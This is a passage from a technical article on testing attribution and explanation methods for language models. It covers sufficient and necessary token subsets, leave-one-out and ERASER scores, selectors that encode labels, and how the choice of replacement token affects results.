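On the sentiment task, o3-mini answered correctly about 96% of the time with the full text and 89% with a random half, so it must have given the same correct answer to both in at least 84% of cases. Showing that the highest-scoring half of a text preserves the model's verdict is therefore weak evidence that the scores found the right words, because a random half usually preserves it too. With the other scoring method, the highest-scoring half did worse than a random one (64% correct against 89%). In math problems, a random half almost never preserves a correct answer, so a half that does is much more informative.

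Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the test questions during training, since the answers are available online. This would explain why the models still answered well after losing so much of the text. But the researchers say their experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as a preference for certain labels, clues in the answer choices, general knowledge and robustness to missing words. To do that, they would need to test the models on newly written or privately held questions, or on altered versions of the old ones.

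For the sentiment task, robustness seems to explain much of the result. A review often expresses its verdict several times. If it contains five words that would each be enough to reveal the verdict, deleting half of the tokens at random removes all five only about 3% of the time. Always giving the same label can't explain the result, because that would be right on only about half of a balanced set of reviews. Memorized answers are harder to rule out, but the model did poorly when given only the lowest-scoring half of the tokens, which suggests that it still needed some of the text.

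Running the model with the whole prompt blanked distinguishes a default answer from one that rests on repeated evidence, because only the default answer survives. Testing a few random subsets of the same size then shows how easily a subset can be sufficient. If 17 out of 20 random subsets preserve the answer, it means little that the chosen subset does too.

### Selections that give the answer away

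Some models pick the important words as part of making their prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model from two networks. The first reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and the second sees only those words and makes the prediction. I'll call this a select-then-predict model. Lei and colleagues wanted selections that were short and sufficient, so they trained both networks together to minimize

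(prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The last term favors unbroken phrases over scattered words. The model was trained on beer reviews and their ratings, with no labels for which words were important. For ratings of a beer's appearance, it kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance.

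This design may not show what the model used, even though the second network sees only the selected words and its prediction can depend only on them. The first network reads the whole text, and its choice of words can encode its own prediction.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, give a simple example. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative. The selector then keeps the first word if the review is positive and the first two if it is negative. Consider these two reviews:

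| Review | Hidden verdict | Words kept | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The songs are lovely and the cast is superb. | positive | The | positive |
| The jokes fall flat and the ending drags. | negative | The jokes | negative |

The second network only has to learn that a one-word selection means "positive" and a two-word selection means "negative" to be exactly as accurate as the hidden classifier. "The jokes" is sufficient for the final prediction, and the second network did use it, but it doesn't show why the review counted as negative.

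Anyone who looked at a few of these selections would notice the trick, so Zheng and colleagues describe a version that is harder to spot. The selector keeps the three most positive words when the hidden verdict is positive and the three most negative words when it is negative. These selections look like good explanations even if the hidden classifier reached its verdict in some other way. Lei and colleagues' model made its selections from the right sentences, so it probably wasn't using a crude code. It could still have used the disguised version, which would also pick sensible words.

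Zheng and colleagues also tested two real select-then-predict models by replacing one word of a film review with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Among replacements that didn't change the prediction, the set of selected words changed 33.5% of the time for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the first model, over 70% of these changes affected words other than the one replaced. A selector that doesn't use a code could also be this unstable, so the result doesn't prove that the models used one, but it makes their selections hard to interpret.

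#### Why training can produce a code

When a model is penalized for the number of words it selects, its best solution can be to use the choice of words as a code for the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for models that learn to select and predict together. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, each image has 784 pixels, so the selector can reserve one pixel for each of the ten digits. When it recognizes a 7, it keeps only the pixel reserved for 7, and the predictor can infer the label from that pixel's position, even if the pixel is plain black background.

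Jethani and colleagues trained an existing method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each image of a digit. Using only that pixel, L2X classified 96.0% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. The researchers then tested the selections with a procedure they call EVAL-X, which uses a separate network trained on images with randomly chosen pixels masked, so that the positions of the visible pixels carried no information about the digit. Given the pixels L2X had selected, this network classified only 11.4% of digits correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

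Jethani and colleagues also propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains the predicting network on random selections in the same way. This prevents the selector and the predicting network from learning a private code together. REAL-X was less accurate than L2X on the digits, at 93.8%, but the separate network got 86.7% right from REAL-X's selections.

#### What counts as encoding

The general idea is that a selection *encodes* the answer if knowing what was selected tells us more about the answer than the selected tokens do by themselves. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a formal definition. Let v be a set of positions in the text, a the tokens in those positions, and y the correct label. A selection method encodes if, for some selections that it actually produces,

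P(y | the method selected v, and v contains a) ≠ P(y | v contains a)

Suppose half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive, and the hidden classifier in the earlier example is right about 92% of both positive and negative reviews. A review that begins with "The" then has a 50% chance of being positive. If we also know that the selector kept only "The", the chance rises to 92%, because the selector's choice of which word to keep adds information.

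A selection can also encode by leaving out a token that determines which other tokens matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain who has a troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector that shows only the relevant image leaves out the test result that determined which image was relevant.

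In an example adapted from Puli and colleagues, the blood test, heart scan and X-ray are each good or bad with equal probability, independently of one another. The patient's outcome matches the relevant image 90% of the time. Among patients with a bad heart scan, the scan is relevant for half, and 90% of those patients have a bad outcome. It is irrelevant for the other half, and 50% of them have a bad outcome. A patient with a bad heart scan therefore has a 70% chance of a bad outcome overall, but the chance is 90% if the selector *chose* to show us that scan.

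Two earlier tests, ROAR and FRESH, fail on this example. They remove the selected features and train a new model on what remains. Puli and colleagues describe a selection as optimal under these tests if the remainder no longer helps to predict the label. Without the relevant image, the blood test and the other image do not help to predict the outcome, so the selection gets the best possible score even though it leaves out the blood test. *Don't be fooled* (2023) similarly argues that when a test trains a new model on altered inputs, a method can score well by encoding the label in the positions of the features it removes.

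The same concern applies to the image classifiers discussed earlier. Carter, Jain and colleagues trained new networks on only 5% of the pixels in each picture and found little loss of accuracy, which they took to mean that those pixels contain real statistical patterns. But they chose the pixels to support the prediction of a network that had seen the whole picture, so the pixels' positions could have revealed the class. Testing the chosen pixels on a network trained on random selections, as in EVAL-X, would help to separate the two explanations.

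#### How well the tests work

EVAL-X scores a selection by how well the selected values predict the label, ignoring the fact that the method selected them. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible score never encodes. But people usually want short selections, which may not be able to reach that score. In the medical example, the average log-probability of the correct outcome is:

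| What the selection shows | EVAL-X score | Information added by the choice |
|---|---|---|
| all three results | −0.33 | 0 |
| only the relevant image | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| always the heart scan | −0.61 | 0 |
| always the blood test | −0.69 | 0 |

Showing all three results scores best, and it doesn't encode. If we allow only one result, however, the encoding selection scores best. The last column gives the conditional mutual information, which measures how much we learn about the outcome from the choice of selection once we know the selected values. Puli and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when a selection doesn't encode. They use it to build another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that this score ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one. In practice we have to estimate these probabilities from data, which is much harder for long texts than for three yes-or-no results.

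Hsia and colleagues also show that EVAL-X can easily mislead on real text. They took a classifier's prediction for a film review and selected the ten words in the review that were most strongly associated with that label in the training data. This method used no information about the classifier except the predicted label. A network trained on random selections recovered the correct label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues counted selections as encoded only if accuracy fell by more than ten points, so these selections passed.

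Language models can produce selections like these when asked to explain an answer. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* reports that a language model's explanations in a sentiment task encoded the label even though the model was prompted to avoid this. A list of words that a model gives as its reasons therefore needs the same scrutiny as a list from a trained selector.

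#### Subsets found by a search

Searching for a sufficient subset in an ordinary language model is safer in one respect, because the model and the search were not trained together and so can't have learned to use the choice of tokens as a signal for the answer. But the search still uses the answer to select tokens that produce it, and those may not be the tokens the model used.

Puli and colleagues discuss the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." Suppose a model correctly labels it negative because of "not great". On its own, "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative review, so a search for the shortest sufficient subset may return "terrible". The model gives the same answer from that word alone, but the word describes the reviewer's day, and the model may have ignored it when given the full text.

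We can check this by editing the full review. If changing "terrible" to "lovely" leaves the answer negative, while changing "not great" to "great" makes it positive, the search found a word that could have produced the answer, but the answer didn't depend on it. If changing "terrible" reverses the answer, the model treated a comment about the day as one about the film.

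## Tokens the answer depends on, and tokens that stand in for each other

The third premise is that the tokens left out of a compact subset made no difference to the answer. A sufficiency test can't establish this, because it removes all of those tokens at once and always keeps the subset. To find out what each of them contributed, we have to remove tokens from the full prompt.

### Removing one token at a time

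The simplest measure of necessity is the leave-one-out value of a token:

LOOᵢ = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without token i)

The right-hand column of the first table about Maria Lind lists these values. A prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full prompt and one for each token.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that may take less compute for long prompts. It assigns each token a number from 0 (present) to 1 (suppressed), which sets how strongly the model's attention to that token is masked. It then estimates all the leave-one-out values together, from derivatives of the output along random combinations of these numbers. The number of runs grows with √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles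 the number of runs. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms of the output's Taylor expansion, which include interactions between the tokens' numbers, shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues' experiments on a model with about a billion parameters were consistent with this assumption.

Whether exact or estimated, a leave-one-out value only describes what happens when one token goes and all the others stay.

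### Two scores for a whole subset

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed a pair of scores for subsets. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it reads x, and let r be the selected tokens:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how necessary the whole subset is, and higher is better. A negative value means the model became more confident without the selected tokens. For sufficiency, lower is better, since a value near zero means the subset alone preserves the model's confidence. Hsia and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order in their experiment with a rigged model.

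We can reuse the review "A dull, tedious film, and not funny" from our explanation of backward selection as an example. The model gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 on the full text.

| Subset | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| not | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| not, funny | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
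| dull, tedious | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| all four words | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 |

"Dull" has better sufficiency than "not" but worse comprehensiveness. Backward selection returned {dull} first, yet removing "dull" from the full review lowers the probability by only 0.04. Comprehensiveness can also fall as a subset grows. For example, removing only "not" leaves a review that calls the film funny, but removing "funny" too takes out that praise.

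For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and compare the result with that for random scores. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, tokens with high gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.124, against 0.072 for random tokens, but their sufficiency was no better than random (0.226 against 0.224). When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, tokens with high attention were slightly more comprehensive than random ones (0.105 against 0.081) and clearly less sufficient (0.583 against 0.487). LIME, which fits a linear formula to the effects of random removals, beat random scores on both measures in both tasks.

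### Copies and near-copies

In *XPROMPT*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) give the example prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The words "doctor" and "patient" shape the story most, but removing either one changes little because the model can infer it from the other. They note that leave-one-out would rank "his" above both.

A low leave-one-out value doesn't prove that a passage didn't matter. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that uses these values to label each of k segments of a text. The rule sets negative values to zero and calculates each segment's share of the total. A segment with a share of at least 1/k counts as support for the answer, and the rule attributes the rest to knowledge the model gained in training. Suppose we add "Her home is in Bergen" to the Lind prompt. Removing either sentence that mentions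 Bergen may then have no effect. If no other sentence has a positive value, the rule attributes the whole answer to training, even though the architect is invented. Removing both sentences together would reveal the mistake.

Some researchers want repeated text to score low, so that repetition doesn't look like independent support. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveler asking the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats this, C says to turn right, and the traveler turns left. They argue that A should get the credit and B almost none. Their score, RISE, measures how much information a part of the context adds about the output once we know all the other parts.

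But Sengupta and colleagues also prove that two exact duplicates both score zero under RISE, so A would get no credit either. This conflicts with their result that adding a redundant passage leaves all existing scores unchanged, because duplicating a passage that had a positive score reduces that score to zero. Zero correctly measures what A's advice adds to B's, but it doesn't mean that the traveler would have turned left without any advice. The Shapley values that Xiao and colleagues use would split the credit between duplicates, but calculating them requires considering every subset of the other tokens.

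### Removing tokens in groups

We can detect tokens that stand in for each other by removing them together. Let E(S) be the effect of removing the set S from the full prompt. For two tokens i and j, define

excess = E({i, j}) − E({i}) − E({j})

The excess is zero if the tokens' separate effects add up to their joint effect. It is positive if either token alone is enough to keep the answer, and negative if the answer depends on both or if the two cancel each other out. In the earlier two-token prompts, the excess is 1 for the film adjectives, −1 for the apples and −2 for the negations.

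In the longer film review, removing "dull" lowers the probability by 0.04, removing "tedious" lowers it by 0.02, and removing both lowers it by 0.15. The single removals add up to only 40% of the joint effect. In log-odds, the effects are 1.14, 0.71 and 2.31, and the single removals add up to 80%. Much of the apparent redundancy therefore arose because the probability was close to its upper limit. This suggests measuring removals in log-odds when a model is very confident. Doing so won't help with true duplicates, where either copy is enough and removing just one has no effect on any scale.

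Testing every group quickly becomes impossible:

| Groups removed | Runs for 30 tokens | Runs for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| single tokens | 30 | 1,000 |
| pairs | 435 | 499,500 |
| triples | 4,060 | 166,167,000 |
| sets of five | 142,506 | about 8 × 10¹² |

In the earlier example, where the prompt names the right city in five places, the answer changes only when all five mentions are removed. Someone who suspects such repetition can delete every mention in a single run, though a search for the name would miss a paraphrase such as "the city on Norway's west coast". Another option is to remove one token and then repeat the leave-one-out test on the rest. In the film review, the effect of removing "tedious" rises from 0.02 to 0.11 once "dull" is gone.

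Chang and colleagues search for a group directly. Their method is joint prompt attribution (JoPA), which the 2024 paper calls XPrompt. It looks for the k tokens whose joint masking most reduces the probability of the original response:

1. Compute the gradient of the response's probability with respect to the mask, once, on the full prompt.
2. Mask the k tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favoring large gradients, and swap them.
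4. Keep the swap if the response becomes less probable, then repeat from step 3 a fixed number of times.

Each attempted swap takes one run, so the number of runs depends on how many swaps are tried rather than how many groups are possible. The search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the leave-one-out program tested.

They masked three tokens in each of about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. For news texts given to a Llama 2 model, masking JoPA's three tokens reduced the response's probability to 60% of its original value. Masking the three tokens with the highest leave-one-out scores reduced it to 91%, and masking three random tokens reduced it to 94%. With another model, Vicuna, the results were much closer, at 32% for JoPA and 38% for leave-one-out. JoPA had an advantage in this test because it searches for tokens that lower this same probability.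 The Llama result still shows that ranking tokens by single removals can miss a much more influential group.

JoPA can miss groups too. If neither "doctor" nor "patient" is masked yet, masking one of them barely changes the probability, so the search is unlikely to keep that swap. Finding the pair then depends on the gradient selecting both words at the start. But the gradient is computed on the full prompt, where each word can stand in for the other.

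### Asking for both properties at once

A method can also search for a subset that is both sufficient and necessary. Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, train a second network to give each token of a text a weight between 0 and 1. They make two altered copies of the text. One blends the low-weight tokens with a mask token, and the other does the same to the high-weight tokens. Training minimizes

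λ₁ · (mismatch between the original prediction and the prediction with high-weight tokens kept) − λ₂ · log(1 − p) + λ₃ · (penalty on total weight)

where p is the probability of the original prediction when the high-weight tokens are masked. The first term rewards sufficiency, the second rewards necessity, and the third keeps the selection small. After this training, the method can also adjust the weights further for each text.

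The method scored well on both ERASER measures, but that doesn't mean it found small sets with both properties. Barkan and colleagues tuned λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ separately for each measure, so the reported sufficiency and comprehensiveness for a text can come from two different selections. In an emotion classification task, before the adjustment to individual texts, they also tried dropping each term:

| Objective | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
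|---|---|---|
| all three terms | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| without the sufficiency term | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| without the necessity term | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Dropping either term improved the score that the remaining term rewards, but the differences were small. After adjustment to each text, the full objective did at least as well as both alternatives on both measures. A prompt may well have a small subset of tokens with both properties, as the question about Ana's apples does.

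In repetitive prompts, no small subset can be both sufficient and necessary. Suppose a prompt contains n interchangeable tokens, any k of which are enough for the answer. A set of t of them is sufficient if t ≥ k. It is necessary, meaning that removing it changes the answer, only if fewer than k tokens remain, which requires t ≥ n − k + 1. With the five mentions of a city, a sufficient set needs one mention and a necessary set needs all five. In the earlier review with 30 critical words, any 15 of which are enough, a sufficient set needs 15 words and a necessary set needs 16. Since k and n − k + 1 add up to n + 1, at least one of them is greater than n/2, so a set with both properties always contains more than half of the interchangeable tokens.

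### How far the two rankings differ

So far we have compared necessity and sufficiency mostly in small examples. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* compares them across whole reasoning traces, by intervening on hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each token's position. For a token i in the trace and the correct answer a:

necessityᵢ = log p(a | question, trace) − log p(a | question, trace with token i's states set to zero)

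sufficiencyᵢ = log p(a | question, with token i's states copied in) − log p(a | question alone)

The second formula uses a run without any trace and copies the token's states into the final position.

In 100 solutions to MATH problems, scored with the model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the necessity and sufficiency rankings had an average correlation of −0.07. Of the top 30% of tokens in one ranking, 28% were also in the top 30% of the other, close to the 30% expected by chance. Keeping the most necessary tokens still worked better than keeping random ones, and the most sufficient tokens recovered far more of the answer's likelihood than random tokens did. In a solution that multiplied $4 by 30, the necessity scores were high for the numbers, while the sufficiency scores were also high for words about buying and spending.

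However, these interventions differ from deleting words, because a token's hidden state already contains information from earlier tokens, and other parts of the network may compensate when it is set to zero. The necessity test also erases a state where it occurred, while the sufficiency test puts it in a position where it wouldn't normally occur. Some of the disagreement between the two measures may come from this difference in edits rather than from the difference between necessity and sufficiency. The comparison also covers only one small model.

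Both measures helped in choosing which tokens to keep when training models to write shorter traces. When Llama-3.1-8B learned from traces cut to half their length, it solved 45.0% of a set of MATH problems if the tokens were chosen by a combined score and 37.5% if they were chosen by sufficiency alone. When the traces kept 80% of their tokens, it solved 49.6% with the combined score and 46.2% with necessity alone.

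*Necessary or Sufficient?* edits the prompt instead, which makes its results easier to interpret. It tests eight settings of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on two tasks. In one, the model reads a client profile with 18 fields and recommends one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rates the risk of a prompt that combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages. Each task had 100 invented cases, and the model ranked its top three factors after each decision.

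To measure necessity, the researchers changed one field to a very different value, or deleted one risky passage, and counted how often the decision changed in three runs. To measure sufficiency, they kept that field or passage, blanked out the others, and counted how often the decision stayed the same.

| | Advisor recommendation | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
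| Correlation of the model's order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Correlation between necessity and sufficiency, by model | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| An unnamed factor is more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor is more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

All the correlations are positive, unlike the one for reasoning traces, but those in the advisor task are weak. They are also rough, because each compares only three factors and each factor's score comes from three runs.

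The last two rows are directly relevant to the third premise. In more than half of the advisor cases, the model left out a factor that mattered more than one it listed. The most necessary unnamed factor changed the decision 70% of the time on average, close to the 73% for the factor that models named first. The lists were still informative, because three fields picked at random from 18 would almost always leave out one stronger than a field picked, if ties were rare. In the risk task, models named attempts to bypass safety rules most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had larger effects by both measures. GPT-5.4 left out a factor more sufficient than one it listed in 76% of advisor cases without reasoning and in 40% with high reasoning effort, but its ordering of the factors did not improve as steadily.

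### Reliance or fragility

The third premise can also fail because of tokens that nobody would think to include in a subset. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, discussed earlier, tested GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, which a program called CLADDER generates from templates. The researchers ran the model 100 times on each question and 100 times on each version with a single token removed. The model answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

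Removing text that the solution requires had much less effect on average. When the researchers deleted the background conditions, the description of which variables affect which, or both, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even after they removed some or all of the probabilities, which makes the questions unanswerable, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. These are averages over many questions, so the deletions may still have changed individual answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

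A simple classifier reached 87% accuracy from features such as the length of the question, the first few probabilities and the presence of certain phrases, which supports the paper's conclusion that the models rely on superficial patterns. But this doesn't show why the word "hard" mattered. The model may have relied on it as a cue for the correct answer. Or the word may have carried no information about the answer, and deleting it disrupted a fragile computation, perhaps because "-working" is odd to read. The word belongs in an explanation of the basis for the answer only in the first case.

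Fragility better explains the result for the question with 8% accuracy, because many different deletions had the same effect and those tokens were probably not all separate cues for the wrong answer. The result could also come from a memorized template that the model matches only when the wording is intact.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the model's preference moved. If each run samples an answer from the model's probabilities, a drop from 100 correct answers out of 100 to almost none means the log-odds shifted by roughly 7 or more. If the system nearly always picks the most probable answer, a tiny shift past an even split would produce the same drop. The log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" would distinguish these cases.

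Two further tests would help show whether the model relies on "hard-working" or its computation is fragile. If "hard-working" is a cue, adding it to similar questions should push the model toward the same answer. If the computation is fragile, rewording other parts of the original question without changing its meaning should reverse the answer about as often as deleting "hard" does.

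## What to put in place of a removed token

The fragment "-working" is an extreme case of a problem with every removal. The model always receives something in place of the original text, even if it is only a shorter sentence. The fourth premise is that the choice of replacement doesn't affect the result.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways a replacement can change the output. The model may lose information that the original value carried. Or the replacement may add information of its own, which they call spoofing, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as a combination that did not occur in training. They study a network's internal components, but the distinction applies equally well to words. Deleting "Bergen" from the prompt about Maria Lind removes the city she lives in, but it also produces "She lives in and works in Oslo", which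 a careful reader would take to mean that she lives in Oslo.

### Six edits to the same word

The word "lives" tells the model which of the two cities to give. Here are six ways to withhold it, with illustrative numbers as before:

| Edit | What the model reads | Probability of "Bergen" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | She lives in Bergen | 0.90 | – |
| deletion | She in Bergen | 0.45 | 0.69 |
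| padding token | She (padding) in Bergen | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| zero embedding | She (all zeros) in Bergen | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| one plausible substitute | She resides in Bergen | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| average over likely substitutes | many versions | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| deliberate change | She studied in Bergen | 0.15 | 1.79 |

Deleting a token shows what the model would write if the user had left it out. This takes one run and works on any model, including one available only through an API. But it also shortens the prompt, moves every later token one position earlier, and usually breaks the grammar.

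Replacing a token with a mask or padding token keeps the text's length and the other tokens' positions, and it also takes one run of the model. The replacement is meant to show what happens when a position holds nothing, but this works only if the model has learned to treat the replacement token as nothing. BERT learned this because its training consisted largely of predicting words hidden by mask tokens. Models that write text from left to right normally never encounter such a token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless masks words in prompts to large language models, turning "He is a green hand" into a sentence with a mask before "hand", and describes the result as free of off-distribution artifacts. Measurements on one such model, described below, make that doubtful.

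Some fillers also have a job of their own. Liu and colleagues avoid the markers that open and close a text, because these can act as attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever the text is about. They reran their comparison of gradient scores with padding tokens in place of zero embeddings. One of their own scores was still the best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so that conclusion, at least, did not depend on the filler. (In the Qwen models, however, the padding token is also the end-of-text marker.)

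Setting the token's embedding to zero, or to the average of many embeddings, also preserves length and positions and takes one run, but it requires access to the model's internals. The test is a little artificial because it measures how the network reacts to an embedding that no word produces. It makes sense as a check on gradient × input, which approximates this edit, but it provides little evidence about prompts that somebody could type.

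Another language model can propose a plausible word to fill the gap. This keeps the sentence grammatical and takes one run of each model. It tests whether the answer would have been different if the writer had chosen another likely word. But likely words often mean the same thing. Replacing "lives" with "resides" can show that the exact wording doesn't matter, but it leaves in place the information about where someone lives. Averaging over many substitutes makes the result depend less on any one word, but requires a run for each substitute.

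Replacing a word with a chosen alternative is the most informative edit for testing whether the answer follows that word. If "Trondheim" replaces "Bergen" and the model now answers "Trondheim", the word in that position supplies the answer. If "Trondheim" replaces "Oslo" instead, "Bergen" should keep its probability of 0.90. The sentence stays grammatical, and each change takes a single run. But someone has to choose the alternative, which is hard for a word like "in". Sometimes several words have to change together. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of sentences such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and "He is cynically false about his childhood". If only the first word changed, the sentence would describe a man being false about a woman's childhood instead of his own.

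### Text unlike anything in training

The usual objection to deleting or masking tokens is that the resulting input is unlike the text the model was trained on. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. They point out that for one trained model, the cause of the drop is unambiguous, because replacing the tokens changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

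Hase and colleagues' own objection is about what people expect from an explanation. When people hear that a word was important, they expect to learn how the model came to interpret that word from its training data. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask. Every word is now compared with the model's prediction for a lone mask. No example in the sentiment data determines that prediction, which depends largely on the random numbers training started from and on the developer's settings, so every importance score partly depends on them too. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what people expect.

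This argument seems right. The objection means that the measured effect may be an accident of one training run and a poor guide to what the model learned about the word, but not that the effect is false.

How improbable the edited text is depends heavily on the model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. One was a general instruction-following version, and the other was trained further on the task itself. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in sentences from film reviews and counted an input as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to replace.

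| Replacement | Off-distribution for the general model | Off-distribution for the task-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| words from a language model | 1–11% | 0–2% |
| deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| no attention to the token | 63–81% | 0% |
| mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| "unknown word" token | 97–100% | 1–2% |

For the general model, replacing tokens with masks produced stranger input than leaving gaps did. The task-trained model had low figures, but these may reflect reduced sensitivity to broken text, since Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that such training can make a model less sensitive to odd wording.

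The choice of replacement also affected which attribution methods looked best. For the task-trained model, the methods ranked similarly under all the replacements. For the general model, the rankings agreed only when a language model had written the new words. In those tests, the language model received the opposite label and tried to reverse the prediction by rewriting the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text. With a good score, it should need to change few tokens. With one of the rewriting models, reversing the task-trained Gemma's prediction took changes to 34% of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient norm and 45% when they were chosen at random. For the general model, it took 41% with the best score and 45% at random. Some of the scores' apparent success on general models may therefore come from the strange inputs used to test them.

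Hase and colleagues ranked the replacements in nearly the opposite order for BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They removed random tokens and measured how much accuracy the models kept. Masks and blocked attention lowered accuracy least. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 percentage points worse than masks, and words drawn from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. One reason for the disagreement is that BERT and RoBERTa learned to handle masks in training, unlike Gemma. Another is that accuracy can fall even when the new text looks natural to the model. A fluent substitute can turn a positive review into a negative one, and the model then loses accuracy for classifying the new text correctly.

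### Training a model to read gaps

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on texts with gaps as well as full texts. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. The model then learns how to respond when most of a text is missing. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on texts with gaps improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

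Training on text with gaps also changed the explanations. On a task about how two sentences relate, Hase and colleagues searched for the subset of tokens that best preserved each prediction. The best subsets from a random search left ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the full text did, but left models trained on gaps 15.4 points less confident. On yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the most damaging tokens that the search found lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained on gaps. Hase and colleagues conclude that off-distribution inputs make it easier to find subsets that push a model's confidence to either extreme. As with input reduction, this suggests that some sufficient subsets are small only because ordinary models are overconfident about fragments, though the extra training may instead have changed which words the models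 rely on.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) builds a test on the same idea. After the model is trained with masks, the test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores, recomputes the scores on the remaining tokens, masks the next 10%, and so on until all are masked. At each step, it checks that the masked text still counts as in-distribution. A scoring method passes if masking the tokens it ranks highest lowers performance faster than masking random tokens.

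Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make training part of the definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an attribution, relative to a stated family of interventions:

- *Agreement*: the change that the scores predict differs from the change observed by no more than a stated tolerance, |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- *Validity*: training exposed the model to inputs altered in this way, or explicitly prepared it for them.

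Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masks because it learned language by restoring masked tokens. On standard benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Someone who is building a model anyway may therefore lose only a modest amount of performance by making masks valid.

For researchers who can't retrain the model, the definition rules out zero embeddings and masks as tests of an ordinary model, however well the scores predict their effects. They can still run a valid test by editing the prompt into another natural prompt. For example, they can deliberately change a value, because "She lives in Trondheim and works in Oslo" is ordinary English of the kind common in the training data.

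### Removing tokens and training again

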